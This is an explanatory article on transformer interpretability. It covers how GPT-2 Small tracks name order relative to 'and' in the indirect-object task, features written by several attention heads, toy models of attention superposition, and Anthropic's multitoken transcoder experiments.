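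The positional signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions did at least 88% as much damage as altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much damage. So the information that later heads use from the induction heads hardly depends on which name is repeated.

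It was still unclear what "position" meant here. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Lengthening the opening, which moves both occurrences by the same amount, left the logit difference at 3.57, which ruled out absolute position. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, took the signal to be whether the repeated name is the first or the second in the opening clause. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, models it the same way. Kissane's group proposed instead that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

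### Three features in layer 5

The test sentences introduce the two names in either order. In the examples here, "John" is always the repeated name, so the opening is either "John and Mary" or "Mary and John".

Kissane and colleagues wrote the output of attention layer 5 as a sum of features plus an error term, then zeroed one feature at a time. Hundreds of features activated at the second "John" in at least one sentence, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. Zeroing the error term had little effect by comparison.

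| Feature | Order in which it matters | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7515 and 27535 | "John and Mary" | This token is a repeat, and its earlier copy came before "and" |
| 44256 | "Mary and John" | This token is a repeat, and its earlier copy came after "and" |

The same three features stood out when the researchers removed each feature only from the values of the S-inhibition heads, so these three affect the answer through the route Wang and colleagues found.

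Deleting features in other layers revealed similar features. Layer 6 has two for repeated tokens that earlier came before "and", one of them specific to names. Layer 3 has one that also responds to "or". Kissane and colleagues describe the layer 3 feature as marking a token that "and" or "or" previously followed, but in its top examples the earlier copy comes after the conjunction, as in "and Flores". They selected these features only for their effect on the answer, without looking for this kind in particular. Ge and colleagues, who found the capital-letter induction feature in GPT-2 Small, also found features related to "and" in this task.

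The features for "came before 'and'" may just be induction features, since induction predicts "and" after a token whose earlier copy came before "and". The induction head would copy "and" as usual, and later heads could use that copy as a sign that "John" was the first name of the pair.

That can't explain the feature for the other order. In "Mary and John went", "went" follows "John", so plain copying would write "went". The layer also needs information about what came before "John". Previous-token heads could carry "and" to "John" and then on to "went", the same two-step route that would let head 5.1 match a longer prefix. Nobody has traced this, but feature 44256 is the clearest sign that an induction layer writes more than the identity of the next token.

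### Testing the account without the autoencoder

The top examples of three features are weak support for a claim about the whole signal. Kissane and colleagues therefore ran the model on the original sentences but replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from altered sentences. If $D$ is the logit difference, the score is

$$\frac{D_{\text{replaced}} - D_{\text{zero}}}{D_{\text{intact}} - D_{\text{zero}}}$$

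where $D_{\text{zero}}$ is the logit difference when zeros replace both outputs.

The first set of altered sentences had new random names, filler text at the start (such as "It was a nice day") and more filler between the two occurrences of the repeated name. These changes removed the token signal, the absolute positions and the distance between the occurrences, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The score was 93%, which contradicts the original guess that distance matters. However, the changes also kept the order of the names, so the result could be explained equally well by whether the repeated name was the first or second name.

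The second experiment distinguishes between those two readings. It changed only "and" to "alongside", leaving the names, their order and the distance unchanged. If only order mattered, the score should have barely dropped, but it fell to 43%.

Because 0% on this scale is the result with zeroed outputs, a score of 43% doesn't mean that the model's preference for the right name fell to 43% of its usual strength. If zeroing left a logit difference of 1.56, for example, a score of 43% would correspond to a difference of about 2.4, and the model would still clearly prefer "Mary".

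Other replacements for "and" gave a wide range of scores:

| Replacement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| Comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

Kissane and colleagues had hypothesised that only position relative to "and" determines the signal, but these scores support a weaker claim. Every replacement did substantial damage, so "and" matters a great deal. But if the signal depended only on that exact word, the replacements should all have done about the same damage. "Plus", perhaps the closest in meaning, preserved more than twice as much as "including". The model may partly recognise other ways of joining two names, or it may combine the conjunction with the names' order.

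Some of the damage may also come from the awkwardness of the altered sentences. "When John, Mary went to the store" is barely grammatical, and the comma scored low even though commas join items in lists. Replacing a different word in the opening clause with an equally awkward one would show how much of the damage comes from awkwardness alone. Replacing "and" with "or" would also be a useful test, since the layer 3 feature responds to both.

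### How a name-mover head uses the signal

Kissane and colleagues next followed the features along one path, from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name-mover head 9.9. They looked at how much attention the final "to" pays to the second name in the opening clause. The part of the attention score that comes through this path is

$$x_5\, W_{OV}^{8.6}\, W_{QK}^{9.9}\, x_9^{\top}$$

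Here $x_5$ is the output of attention layer 5, and $x_9$ is the residual stream at the second name, just before head 9.9. The two matrices describe what head 8.6 copies and what head 9.9 matches. Splitting both vectors into features and error terms turns the product into a table with one score for each pair of terms, one from each vector.

Eight pairs explain 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 sentences. Each pair combines one of four layer 5 features with one of two residual-stream features, both of which activate on names that follow "and". Together, the entries with an error term explain only about 15%, so the result does not depend mainly on what the dictionaries failed to capture.

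The effect of the pairs depends on the order of the names:

| Opening | What the layer 5 features represent | Effect on attention to the name after "and" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "John and Mary" | "John" came before "and" | Raises attention to "Mary" |
| "Mary and John" | "John" came after "and" | Lowers attention to "John" |

"S-inhibition" therefore only partly describes head 8.6. In the first order, the head promotes the right name as well as suppressing the wrong one.

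This calculation uses weights and activations for a single path, and it assumes that 8.6 attends to the second "John". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a similar route into another name mover, 10.0. Using features defined in advance from known properties of the sentences, they found that the S-inhibition heads influence 10.0's query through the position and identity of the repeated name, and hardly at all through the identity of the other name. This supports the route but doesn't establish what "position" consists of.

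### "And", or any parallel pair?

Later work suggests that the signal is broader by the time it reaches the name movers. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of 3,000 sentences, working backwards from each head's attention to the earlier outputs that caused it. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits separated cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names. Head 9.9 appeared in both groups but received very different inputs to its query.

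For "Jack and Kelly ... Jack", they labelled the signal from 8.6 to 9.9 as "second item in a parallel pair". Four other heads had marked "Kelly" with the same property, so 9.9 attended to "Kelly". This agrees with the finding that the circuit promotes the correct name in this order. But the signal is also strong in text that doesn't involve "and", such as code that lists "a1" then "a2". When the names were in the other order, the labels were vaguer, along the lines of a token that completes a sequence.

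The two accounts are compatible if they describe different stages. Layer 5 may detect the conjunction, and head 8.6 may turn that into a more general signal about pairs. A general signal would also help explain why "plus" works better than "including". But the labels came from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals passed their interpretability test, which required only that a label fit the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text.

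The evidence for the "and" account comes only from GPT-2 Small, and other models seem to solve the task differently. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead of the order of the names. In Gemma 2 2B, they did not group cleanly by either.

### Which heads deserve the credit

The dictionaries were not good enough to follow features all the way from the names to the answer. Kissane and colleagues tested each layer's dictionary by splicing its reconstruction into the model on these sentences:

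| Attention layers | Effect of the reconstruction |
| --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | Logit difference stays close to normal |
| 0, 7 and 8 | Logit difference falls noticeably |
| 9 to 11 | Logit difference rises, but the model's predictions change a lot overall |

The rise in the last three layers is probably a different kind of failure. Some late heads normally lower the logit of the right name, and the dictionaries may lack features for what these heads write. Kissane and colleagues suggest that late layers need a separate feature for each name, and that most names are too rare in the training text for the dictionary to learn one. Reconstruction is also poor in layers 7 and 8, which contain the S-inhibition heads. The path calculation avoided this problem by using the weights of head 8.6 directly.

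Even in layer 5, where the dictionary works well, a feature describes the output of the whole layer, not necessarily that of its induction head, 5.5. The replacement experiments changed the outputs of all 12 heads in each of two layers. Layer 5 also contains the long-prefix head 5.1 and two heads, 5.8 and 5.9, that Wang and colleagues call fuzzy induction heads. These two attend to the token after the first "John", but only weakly or along with other tokens.

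Two results give good reason to suspect head 5.5 in particular. It was the only head in layer 5 that Wang and colleagues found to have a significant effect through the values of the S-inhibition heads. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reached a similar result by splitting the model's weight matrices into simple components. They traced information about a repeated name through the value weights of 5.5 to an output component that behaves like induction, and from there to head 8.6.

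The components highlighted in 5.5 concern names and the tokens that follow them, not "and". But the analysis used a single sentence, which begins "When Mary and John went", so the induction head attended to "went". A sentence beginning "When John and Mary went" would be a better test, because there the head attends to "and".

This evidence doesn't show that head 5.5 alone writes the three features. Direct feature attribution at the second "John" would measure each head's contribution to them. Repeating the "alongside" experiment on only the output of 5.5 would show how much of the damage that head accounts for. If most of the damage appeared only when several heads changed together, the heads would carry the signal jointly.

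## A feature written by several heads, and what attention superposition means

In GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that several heads clearly write together. It comes from the same dictionary as the "board" feature and activates in questions that start with "Which". In "Which of these rivers is longest?", it would be active on the words between "Which" and the question mark. It mainly raises the logits of question marks, which helps the model end the question correctly.

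The researchers checked this reading with a rule that marks up to ten tokens after "Which" and stops at the first punctuation mark. Strong activations fell almost entirely on marked positions. The medium-strength activations elsewhere were all in questions that began with "which" in lowercase, a case the rule ignored. Weak activations were more mixed, as they were for "board".

Head 1.6 accounts for 94% of the variance in the "board" feature, whereas three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in the "Which" feature.

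### What the three heads do

Across all the heads, "Which" tokens explain more than half of the variance in the feature, and over 95% when its activation is above 2. Each of the three main heads also draws mostly on "Which" tokens, so they move much the same information.

The researchers used activation patching, as they had for "board", to find where that information comes from. In layer 0, the MLP mattered much more than the attention heads. When they split the MLP's output at "Which" into features, one stood out, and it seems to represent the token "Which" itself.

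This is simpler than induction. The "board" feature needs a previous-token head to label the source position first, but here a head only needs to read which token is at a position, which any head in layer 1 can do. That may make it easy for several heads to learn the same function.

The heads don't attend in exactly the same way, though. In one text with two "Which" tokens, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both, so their query and key weights must differ. They may even follow different rules. One head might attend to the first token of the sentence, for example, and another to the token after the last question mark. In most questions, both rules would pick out "Which".

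Head 1.5 matters according to direct feature attribution but not according to the decoder weights, and the researchers did not fully understand why. The encoder may use the head's output as evidence that the text is a "Which" question, while other features reconstruct that output. If so, a head can help activate a feature without being part of what the feature represents.

### How common such features are

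The researchers also measured how much of each feature's variance its top head explains, and plotted a histogram of these shares for the whole dictionary. One head explains nearly all the variance in some features, while others draw on many of the layer's eight heads, so neither the "which" feature nor the "board" feature is a lone exception.

The histogram probably makes features look more concentrated than they are, because squaring the contributions inflates the top head's share, as it did for "board". A head that supplies half of a feature's activation would have an 87.5% share after squaring if the other seven heads split the rest equally.

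Averaging over many texts can also make a feature look more widely shared among heads than it is. Jermyn and colleagues point out that the heads' contributions to a feature of this kind vary from prompt to prompt. If one head writes a feature in half of the texts and another head writes it in the rest, each gets 50% of the credit, though they never write it together. A histogram of the top head's share on each token would distinguish this case from one in which several heads write the feature on the same token.

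### Two signs of attention superposition

Features like "Which" are of interest because of attention superposition, the hypothesis that a layer packs in more attention behaviours than it has heads. A behaviour here means attending from one kind of token to another and moving particular information between them. If the hypothesis is true, He and colleagues expect to see two things:

- One behaviour is spread over several heads.
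- One head takes part in several behaviours.

The "Which" feature is a candidate for the first sign, and the inspection of GPT-2 Small suggests that the second is common. But a layer can show both signs without having more behaviours than heads. Suppose two heads share only two behaviours, and each head does half of each. Someone could rearrange the weights into two new heads with one behaviour each, without losing anything.

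Superposition in the strict sense also requires more behaviours than the heads can keep apart, so that the behaviours interfere with each other, as three features did when they shared a plane. Researchers have built several toy models to test whether this happens in attention heads, and the first shows how easy it is to mistake something else for superposition.

### The first toy model and its flaw

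In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. A skip-trigram is a rule such as "if '0' appeared earlier and the current token is '1', predict '4'".

They chose rules that a single head cannot combine. For example, a second rule might be to predict "5" if "0" appeared earlier and the current token is "2". A head following this rule and the one above can attend from both "1" and "2" back to "0". But its OV circuit reads only the token it attends to, so it writes the same output in both cases and cannot predict "4" after "1" and "5" after "2". Jermyn, Olah and Henighan call such rules OV-incoherent.

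When there were more of these rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition and warned against studying one head in isolation, because looking at only part of a shared circuit can be misleading.

They did not yet understand how the models solved the task. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out a two-head version. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if "0" had appeared. Head 1 attends to "0" if it is there and otherwise to the current token, where it writes the exact opposite of head 0. If each head changes logits by 10, the result is:

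| Text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "0", later "1" | Raises "4" by 10 | Attends to "0" and writes nothing | "4" rises by 10 |
| "1", with no earlier "0" | Raises "4" by 10 | Attends to "1" and lowers "4" by 10 | No change |
| "0", later "2" | Raises "5" by 10 | Attends to "0" and writes nothing | "5" rises by 10 |
| "2", with no earlier "0" | Raises "5" by 10 | Attends to "2" and lowers "5" by 10 | No change |

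The two heads can handle many such rules with zero loss, so there was no shortage of heads and no interference to tolerate, even with far more rules than heads. The task has two parts, one that predicts and one that cancels the prediction when "0" is missing. Conerly, Jermyn and Olah were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for this phenomenon.

This division was hidden in trained models because each head handled a subset of the rules instead of one part of the division. Each head presumably predicted for some of its rules and cancelled for others, so either head alone would look like an arbitrary mixture.

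*Gated Attention Blocks* later used the same kind of data to test a way to undo the mixture. It trained a modified attention layer to reproduce the original layer's outputs, with a penalty that kept most of its heads inactive. Each behaviour that the original spread over several heads ended up in a single new head. This is evidence that a replacement layer can separate mixed behaviours. But because two heads can solve this task perfectly, the result does not show that the method works when behaviours interfere with each other.

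### Five behaviours in two heads

A later toy model creates a real shortage. For Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly started with five artificial heads, each of which had one behaviour. They then trained a model to imitate all five with only two heads:

1. They gave each artificial head fixed random OV weights $W_k$, most of them zero.
2. For each example, they generated random numbers for the residual stream $X$ and a sparse random attention pattern $A_k$ for each artificial head.
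3. The correct output was the sum of what the five heads write, $\sum_k A_k X W_k$, with negative values set to zero.
4. The model received the five patterns and learned a matrix that mixed them into two. It used the same matrix to mix the five sets of OV weights into two.
5. Training adjusted the matrix to bring the model's output close to the correct one.

The matrix has two numbers for each behaviour, which state how much of it goes into each head. These two numbers form a vector $m_k$ in a plane. Multiplying out the two heads gives the model's output before negative values become zero:

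$$\sum_k \sum_l (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A_k X W_l$$

When $k$ and $l$ are the same, the term is one of the five that the model should produce. The other terms are interference, in which one behaviour determines where to attend and a different one what to move. They would vanish if all five vectors were at right angles, but a plane can hold only two such vectors. For example, if the five vectors had length one and were spaced 72 degrees apart, each behaviour would have an interference weight of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the remaining two.

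Jermyn, Olah and Conerly found that the trained vectors formed a geometric pattern much like those that features form in Anthropic's earlier toy models of superposition. The pattern tended to disappear when the OV weights were dense, which makes sense because an interference term does little harm if its OV weights are mostly zero.

This model fits the strict definition, since two heads can't reproduce five independent behaviours exactly. He and colleagues cite it as a direct demonstration of attention superposition. But it shows only that sharing heads can be worthwhile when the model is given separate behaviours and their attention patterns, and so never has to compute where to attend. Its mixing matrix could also give a head negative attention weights, which a real head cannot have.

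### Two heads that rule out different answers

In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe looked for another reason why a model might spread a behaviour over several heads. In their task, the current token is always "0", and exactly two earlier tokens are between "1" and "4". There are ten possible pairs, ignoring order and allowing repeats, and each has its own correct next token. For example, the next token for "1" and "4" is "3". What a head should copy from one token therefore depends on the other.

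A model with two heads and five numbers per head solved this perfectly. Each head had a strict order of preference and attended only to the highest-ranked token in the text. Head 0 preferred "2", then "3", "4" and "1". Head 1 had the reverse order, so between them the heads always covered both tokens. For a text that contains "3" and "4", they do this:

| | Head 0 | Head 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attends to | "3" | "4" |
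| Token this rules out | "2" | "1" |
| Pairs whose answers it raises | 3+3, **3+4**, 3+1 | 4+4, **4+3**, 4+2 |

Only the answer for "3" and "4" gets a boost from both heads. If "2" had been in the text, head 0 would have attended to it instead, so attending to "3" lets the head write information about tokens it is not attending to.

The heads in this example work better together, but the two-head model spread the work between them even though there was again no shortage of heads. Greenspan and Wynroe found that one head can solve the task if it outputs at least four numbers. It could, for instance, attend equally to both tokens and, for each one, add 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair is that token twice. For "3" and "4", the right answer then gets an average of 2, and no other gets more than 1.5.

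A narrower version is a better candidate. Its two heads output only one number each, so the model had to distinguish ten answers using two numbers, and it could still solve the task. The heads sometimes split their attention between tokens, which made the solution much harder to understand.

### Other reasons for a feature to span several heads

Even outside toy models, a feature that spans several heads has at least four possible explanations other than superposition.

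The heads may be redundant, with each doing the whole job and the others serving as spares. Kissane's group suggested that this could help if most heads have several roles. One of a head's other roles may disrupt the job, but that is unlikely to happen in every head at once if their other roles differ. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, can also encourage spares, but GELU-2L was trained without it.

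**Merged features.** The heads may write slightly different things that usually occur together, which the dictionary then combines into one feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one joint feature is penalized less than several separate ones. Merging is a problem for He and colleagues, who use features written by several heads as evidence for attention superposition, because their argument assumes that each feature represents one thing.

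Several heads may each supply part of the strong signal a feature needs to activate. Their contributions to the feature always add exactly before the threshold is applied, so together they can activate a feature that none of them could activate alone. For example, if a feature activates only when the sum exceeds 2, three heads that each contribute 1 will activate it, but any two of them will not.

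Several heads may each perform a task imperfectly and correct one another's errors. In the first toy model, head 0 predicts "4" whether or not "0" has appeared, and head 1 removes the prediction when it is wrong.

Small trained transformers give some support to several of these. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that the effects of the induction heads in one such model add up and that the heads are partly redundant. The paper tests the hypothesis that later heads form to reduce the errors that earlier ones leave, by keeping one second-layer head at a time and switching off the rest. Head 3, which had the highest induction score, made more mistakes when copying labels 1 and 3, while Heads 1 and 5 made almost none on those labels. But in another test, the heads did not emerge in the order the hypothesis predicted.

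Average behaviour can hide this kind of division. In a model studied in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), all the second-layer heads seemed to do the same thing on average, and each put about 0.8 of its attention on the correct token. On individual sequences, though, their attention often differed, and their combined effect was not the sum of their separate effects. The paper suggests superposition as an explanation but calls the evidence preliminary. Heads that correct each other's errors could also produce much the same results.

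### How to tell the explanations apart

Deleting a head and watching the feature's activation before the threshold cannot separate the explanations. It always falls by exactly that head's contribution. The useful evidence is in how the contributions change between texts, and in what happens to the model's predictions:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Redundancy | Any one head is enough to keep the predictions almost unchanged |
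| Merged features | Different heads contribute in different texts, and a larger dictionary splits the feature |
| Adding up | The heads contribute in the same texts, and the prediction weakens with each one removed |
| Cancelling errors | Some contributions are negative where the feature should be off, and deleting those heads turns it on |
| Superposition | The behaviours interfere, and a model with more heads keeps them apart |

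These are not exclusive, since heads in superposition could also correct each other's errors.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives an example of the last kind of evidence, using small transformers trained to solve several regression problems at once. With two heads for every problem, each pair of heads worked on its own problem. With only three heads for two problems, all three worked on both. Head 1 did more for the second problem and head 2 for the first, while head 3 was more balanced and had both positive and negative components. The sharing appeared when heads were scarce, which is good evidence that scarcity caused it. The experiment is much harder with a language model, because nobody has a list of its behaviours, and a model with more heads may learn more of them.

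Luger and colleagues report that no one had confirmed an example of attention superposition in a real language model by May 2026, although they suspect that some behaviours span several heads. Two findings support their suspicion indirectly. Jermyn and colleagues found that learned features fit worse when each could use only one head, and He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the attention units they learned span several heads.

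Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear from a few heads together. Several heads that Anthropic studied earlier, which help Claude Haiku 3.5 decide where to break lines, do not qualify because each makes sense by itself, even though together they do something complex. Another kind of example would be a behaviour that appears only in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

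### Why "Which" remains undecided

Kissane's group declined to say whether the "Which" feature is a case of attention superposition. The different attention patterns are evidence against it, because they suggest that the heads are doing different things. But the heads all attend to "Which" tokens, and when there are two, it may not matter which one a head uses. The researchers were also unsure whether heads that attend to the same token for different reasons should count as attention superposition. They preferred to understand a few cases well before settling on a definition.

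The "Which" feature is a poor candidate for attention superposition by the standard Luger and colleagues propose. Each of its three main heads is fairly easy to understand on its own, at least for this feature, because it attends back to "Which" and copies that information. Redundancy, merging and adding up all seem more likely, but the published measurements don't distinguish between them.

One useful test is a sentence such as "Tell me: Which river is longest?", where "Which" is neither the first token nor the one after a question mark. A head that relies on either of those cues should stop contributing, which would point to merged features. A second test is text just after a question ends, where "Which" is still in the context but the feature should be off. If every head's contribution drops to about zero there, each head can detect the end of the question on its own. If one head still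 contributes and another cancels it with a negative contribution, the heads are correcting each other's errors.

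## One head or many per feature: Anthropic's tests on an 18-layer model

The "Which" feature is only one case, and it could use several heads for some special reason. In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic ran a broader test on an 18-layer language model. They limited every feature in a dictionary to one head and looked at how much worse the dictionary got. They give few exact numbers and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

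### Multitoken transcoders

A dictionary trained on attention outputs models what the heads produce, but not how they move features between tokens. Jermyn and colleagues wanted to restrict that movement, so they needed a dictionary that models it. They extended the transcoder, a sparse network that takes an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders are at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

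An ordinary transcoder treats each position separately, as an MLP does. A multitoken transcoder reads the residual stream at every position in a text and predicts what the attention layer will write at every position. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes feature activations at each source position, as in a sparse autoencoder. Feature $i$ has activation $f_i(s)$ at position $s$.
2. Each feature has a head loading vector, with one number $\ell_{i,k}$ for each head in the layer. These numbers mix the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern, which carries the feature's activation to position $t$:

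$$g_i(t) = \sum_s \Bigl(\sum_k \ell_{i,k}\, A^k_{t,s}\Bigr) f_i(s)$$

3. A decoder multiplies each $g_i(t)$ by the feature's output direction and adds up the results.

The attention patterns $A^k$ come from the original model, so the transcoder learns only what to move and which heads' patterns to use. The loading vector also has an entry for an artificial head that attends only to the current position, so a feature can stay where it is. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on the source activations. Jermyn and colleagues also penalize values below the activation threshold, usually much more weakly, and found this an easy way to prevent dead features.

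Loadings can be negative. For example, suppose a feature for "Potter" has activation 2 at that token in "Harry Potter put down the letter. Then Harry". The layer has three heads, and the feature's loadings are 1, 1 and −1. With invented attention weights, the feature moves as follows:

| Attention to "Potter" from | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mixed pattern | Activation moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
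| The second "Harry" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "letter" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder then adds 1.6 times the direction for "'Potter' comes next" at the second "Harry" and nothing at "letter". All three heads attend from "letter" to "Potter", perhaps for unrelated reasons, but the mixture cancels out this attention.

No single head could produce the same result. Head 2 comes closest, but with a loading of 2, it would move 1.6 to "Harry" and also 0.8 to "letter". That error would remain unless another feature in the dictionary corrected it.

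Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features, many of which had clear attention patterns. One feature attends to surprising items, such as a few 2s scattered through a list of 1s. Others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. This is a common pattern, but the researchers don't know what it is for.

### Restricting each feature to one head

For the main test, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version that keeps only the top entry in each loading vector. At the same reconstruction error, its L0 was usually two to four times as high. Its features also looked worse. They moved information between seemingly unrelated tokens much more often, as head 2 would from "Potter" to "letter" in the example.

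The researchers consider this moderate evidence for attention superposition. They find it more persuasive because the transcoder mixes attention patterns the same way Anthropic's toy model does, which has five behaviours in two heads.

Restricting each feature to one head made reconstruction worse, which shows that the heads' attention patterns differ in ways that matter for the layer's output. If two heads were redundant in the simplest way, always attending to the same places, one head's pattern could replace both, with a larger output vector making up the difference. The restriction would then have had no effect on reconstruction.

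This result does not show that the layer has more behaviours than heads. Suppose one head attends to "Which" from the first half of a question and another attends to it from the second half. The restricted dictionary needs two features, both active at "Which", while the unrestricted one needs only one. The restricted dictionary would also need extra features if two heads shared two behaviours that could be rearranged into one per head.

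A minority of features that need many heads could account for most of the increase, so a ratio of two to four also doesn't mean that a typical feature uses two to four heads. The comparison covers the whole dictionary, and induction may be an exception. He and colleagues suggest that single heads perform most of the induction, and they ask why models spread other behaviours over several. Measuring the increase for induction features alone would test whether induction is an exception.

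Jermyn and colleagues also tested whether features can be learned without accounting for how heads move them. They trained an encoder as part of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, then passed its features to a second decoder that moved each one through a single head. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a normal single-head transcoder. Many attended too broadly or mixed unrelated behaviours. Reconstruction was somewhat better when very few features were active, but otherwise about the same or substantially worse.

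The transcoder's features were only somewhat cleaner than the autoencoder's in a looser comparison that paired each autoencoder feature with whichever head moved it most in a given text. Together, these results suggest that where a head attends and what it moves are linked, so features that describe a token well may be poor units for describing what heads do with it.

### Which heads the induction features use

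The transcoder learned features that clearly do induction and load mainly on known induction heads. Several of these features often have nearly identical loadings.

Features with the same loadings share an attention pattern and differ only in the information they move. If one induction head copied "board" and another copied "dash", the features for those tokens would have different loadings. Near-identical loadings are therefore evidence that the heads in this layer do not simply divide the vocabulary between them.

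The heads could still divide the work in other ways. In GPT-2 Small, the two features for a repeated hyphen belong mainly to different heads, one for short prefixes and one for long ones, so the two features' loadings would differ. Jermyn and colleagues found a separate cluster of features for induction in code, which suggests that the mixture of heads can depend on the kind of text. They do not say whether any clusters differ in prefix length.

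### One wide operation or many narrow ones

Each transcoder feature moves information along one direction, so a wide copying operation would appear as a cluster of features, while a skip-trigram would need only one. If attention behaviours came in these two kinds, there should be many small clusters of loadings and a few very large ones.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for this with k-means clustering, which sorts vectors into $k$ groups around $k$ centres. They varied $k$ over many orders of magnitude, and the cluster sizes always followed a smooth power law, so no particular size separates narrow behaviours from wide ones. In a power law, each doubling in size makes clusters rarer by the same factor. If there were 800 clusters of ten features and 200 of twenty, there would be about 50 of forty.

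The researchers suggest that induction behaviours form a continuum, somewhere between one universal copying rule and a separate rule for every token. Some induction features may belong to broad operations that copy much of the information at a token, and others to narrower operations that copy only part of it.

Cluster size is only a rough measure of width, though, because it depends partly on dictionary size, as the number of features in the "board" family does. A cluster can also combine unrelated behaviours. If head 1.6 were the only head in GELU-2L that moved its induction and punctuation features, all of them would have the same loadings.

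A more direct test, which Jermyn and colleagues think is worth trying, would let each feature move several dimensions at once. If one such feature could replace a cluster of the current ones without increasing the error, that would be good evidence that the cluster is one operation.

The team's first approach aimed to find units of the right width automatically. They trained a layer with many heads to imitate the original attention layer, and they penalised each head by

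$$\bigl[\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_*\, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\,\bigr]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It tends to grow with the number of directions that the matrix uses. If each direction adds 1 to the norm and $\beta = 0.75$, the penalties are:

| Behaviour | One wide head | Separate narrow heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
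| Ten independent skip-trigrams | $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} \approx 32$ | 10 heads, total 10 |
| Induction with ten tokens to match and ten to copy | $(10 \times 10)^{0.75} \approx 32$ | 100 heads, total 100 |

Induction needs 100 narrow heads, one for each ordered pair of the ten tokens. The penalty therefore favours splitting skip-trigrams into separate heads but keeping induction in one. The trained layer contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and heads that appeared to do induction. But the results were always messy, probably because of problems with training, and the team turned to simpler experiments.

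### Value vectors in layers 4 and 10

Each transcoder covered only one layer, but a model can have induction heads in several layers. To look for representations that span layers, Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. They concatenated the heads' value vectors (the information each head could move from a token) and trained sparse autoencoders on the result.

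Anthropic's researchers trained one autoencoder on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both layers together. They then compared the combined L0 of the two separate autoencoders with that of the joint one. At the same error, the joint autoencoder used about half as many active features. At the same L0, its normalised error was lower by roughly 0.3. The researchers call this significant evidence for representations shared across layers.

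The size of the advantage may depend on how Anthropic combined the errors. They added the two separate errors and divided by $\sqrt2$, without explaining why. If the normalised error is the share of variance left unexplained, and both layers vary equally, the combined error should be the average. With an error of 0.30 in each layer, their formula gives 0.42 instead of 0.30, which would make the separate autoencoders look worse than they are.

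### Shared computation or correlated values

Even a real halving of L0 could occur without the two layers computing anything together. Information about "Potter" can stay in the residual stream at that token from layer 4 to layer 10, so heads in both layers can read it. A joint dictionary needs only one feature for this information, instead of the two needed by separate dictionaries.

If two layers each have 40 active features and share all of them, merging the duplicates reduces the total from 80 to 40. If they share only half, the total falls to 60. Merging duplicates can therefore cut the total by about half at most, and only when the layers share nearly all their active features. Information that persists in the residual stream is a simpler explanation for such broad overlap than a joint mechanism for induction.

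Value vectors also exist at every token, whether or not any head attends to it. The experiment shows that heads in the two layers can move similar information, but not that they move it to the same places or for the same purpose.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, found a similar saving in the residual stream of an 18-layer model. A crosscoder is a dictionary whose features can read from and write to several layers. Theirs covered all the layers and used far fewer active features in total than separate autoencoders. They attribute its better performance for a given number of features to redundancy between layers, whose activations are linearly correlated.

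Anthropic's researchers distinguish features that persist after one layer has computed them from cross-layer superposition, in which several layers compute a feature jointly. Many of their features grew gradually over several layers. This is consistent with joint computation, but it could also happen if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it. They think circuit analysis is the best way to distinguish these explanations. However, many features changed direction between layers while remaining strong, which suggests that the model does more than pass them along unchanged.

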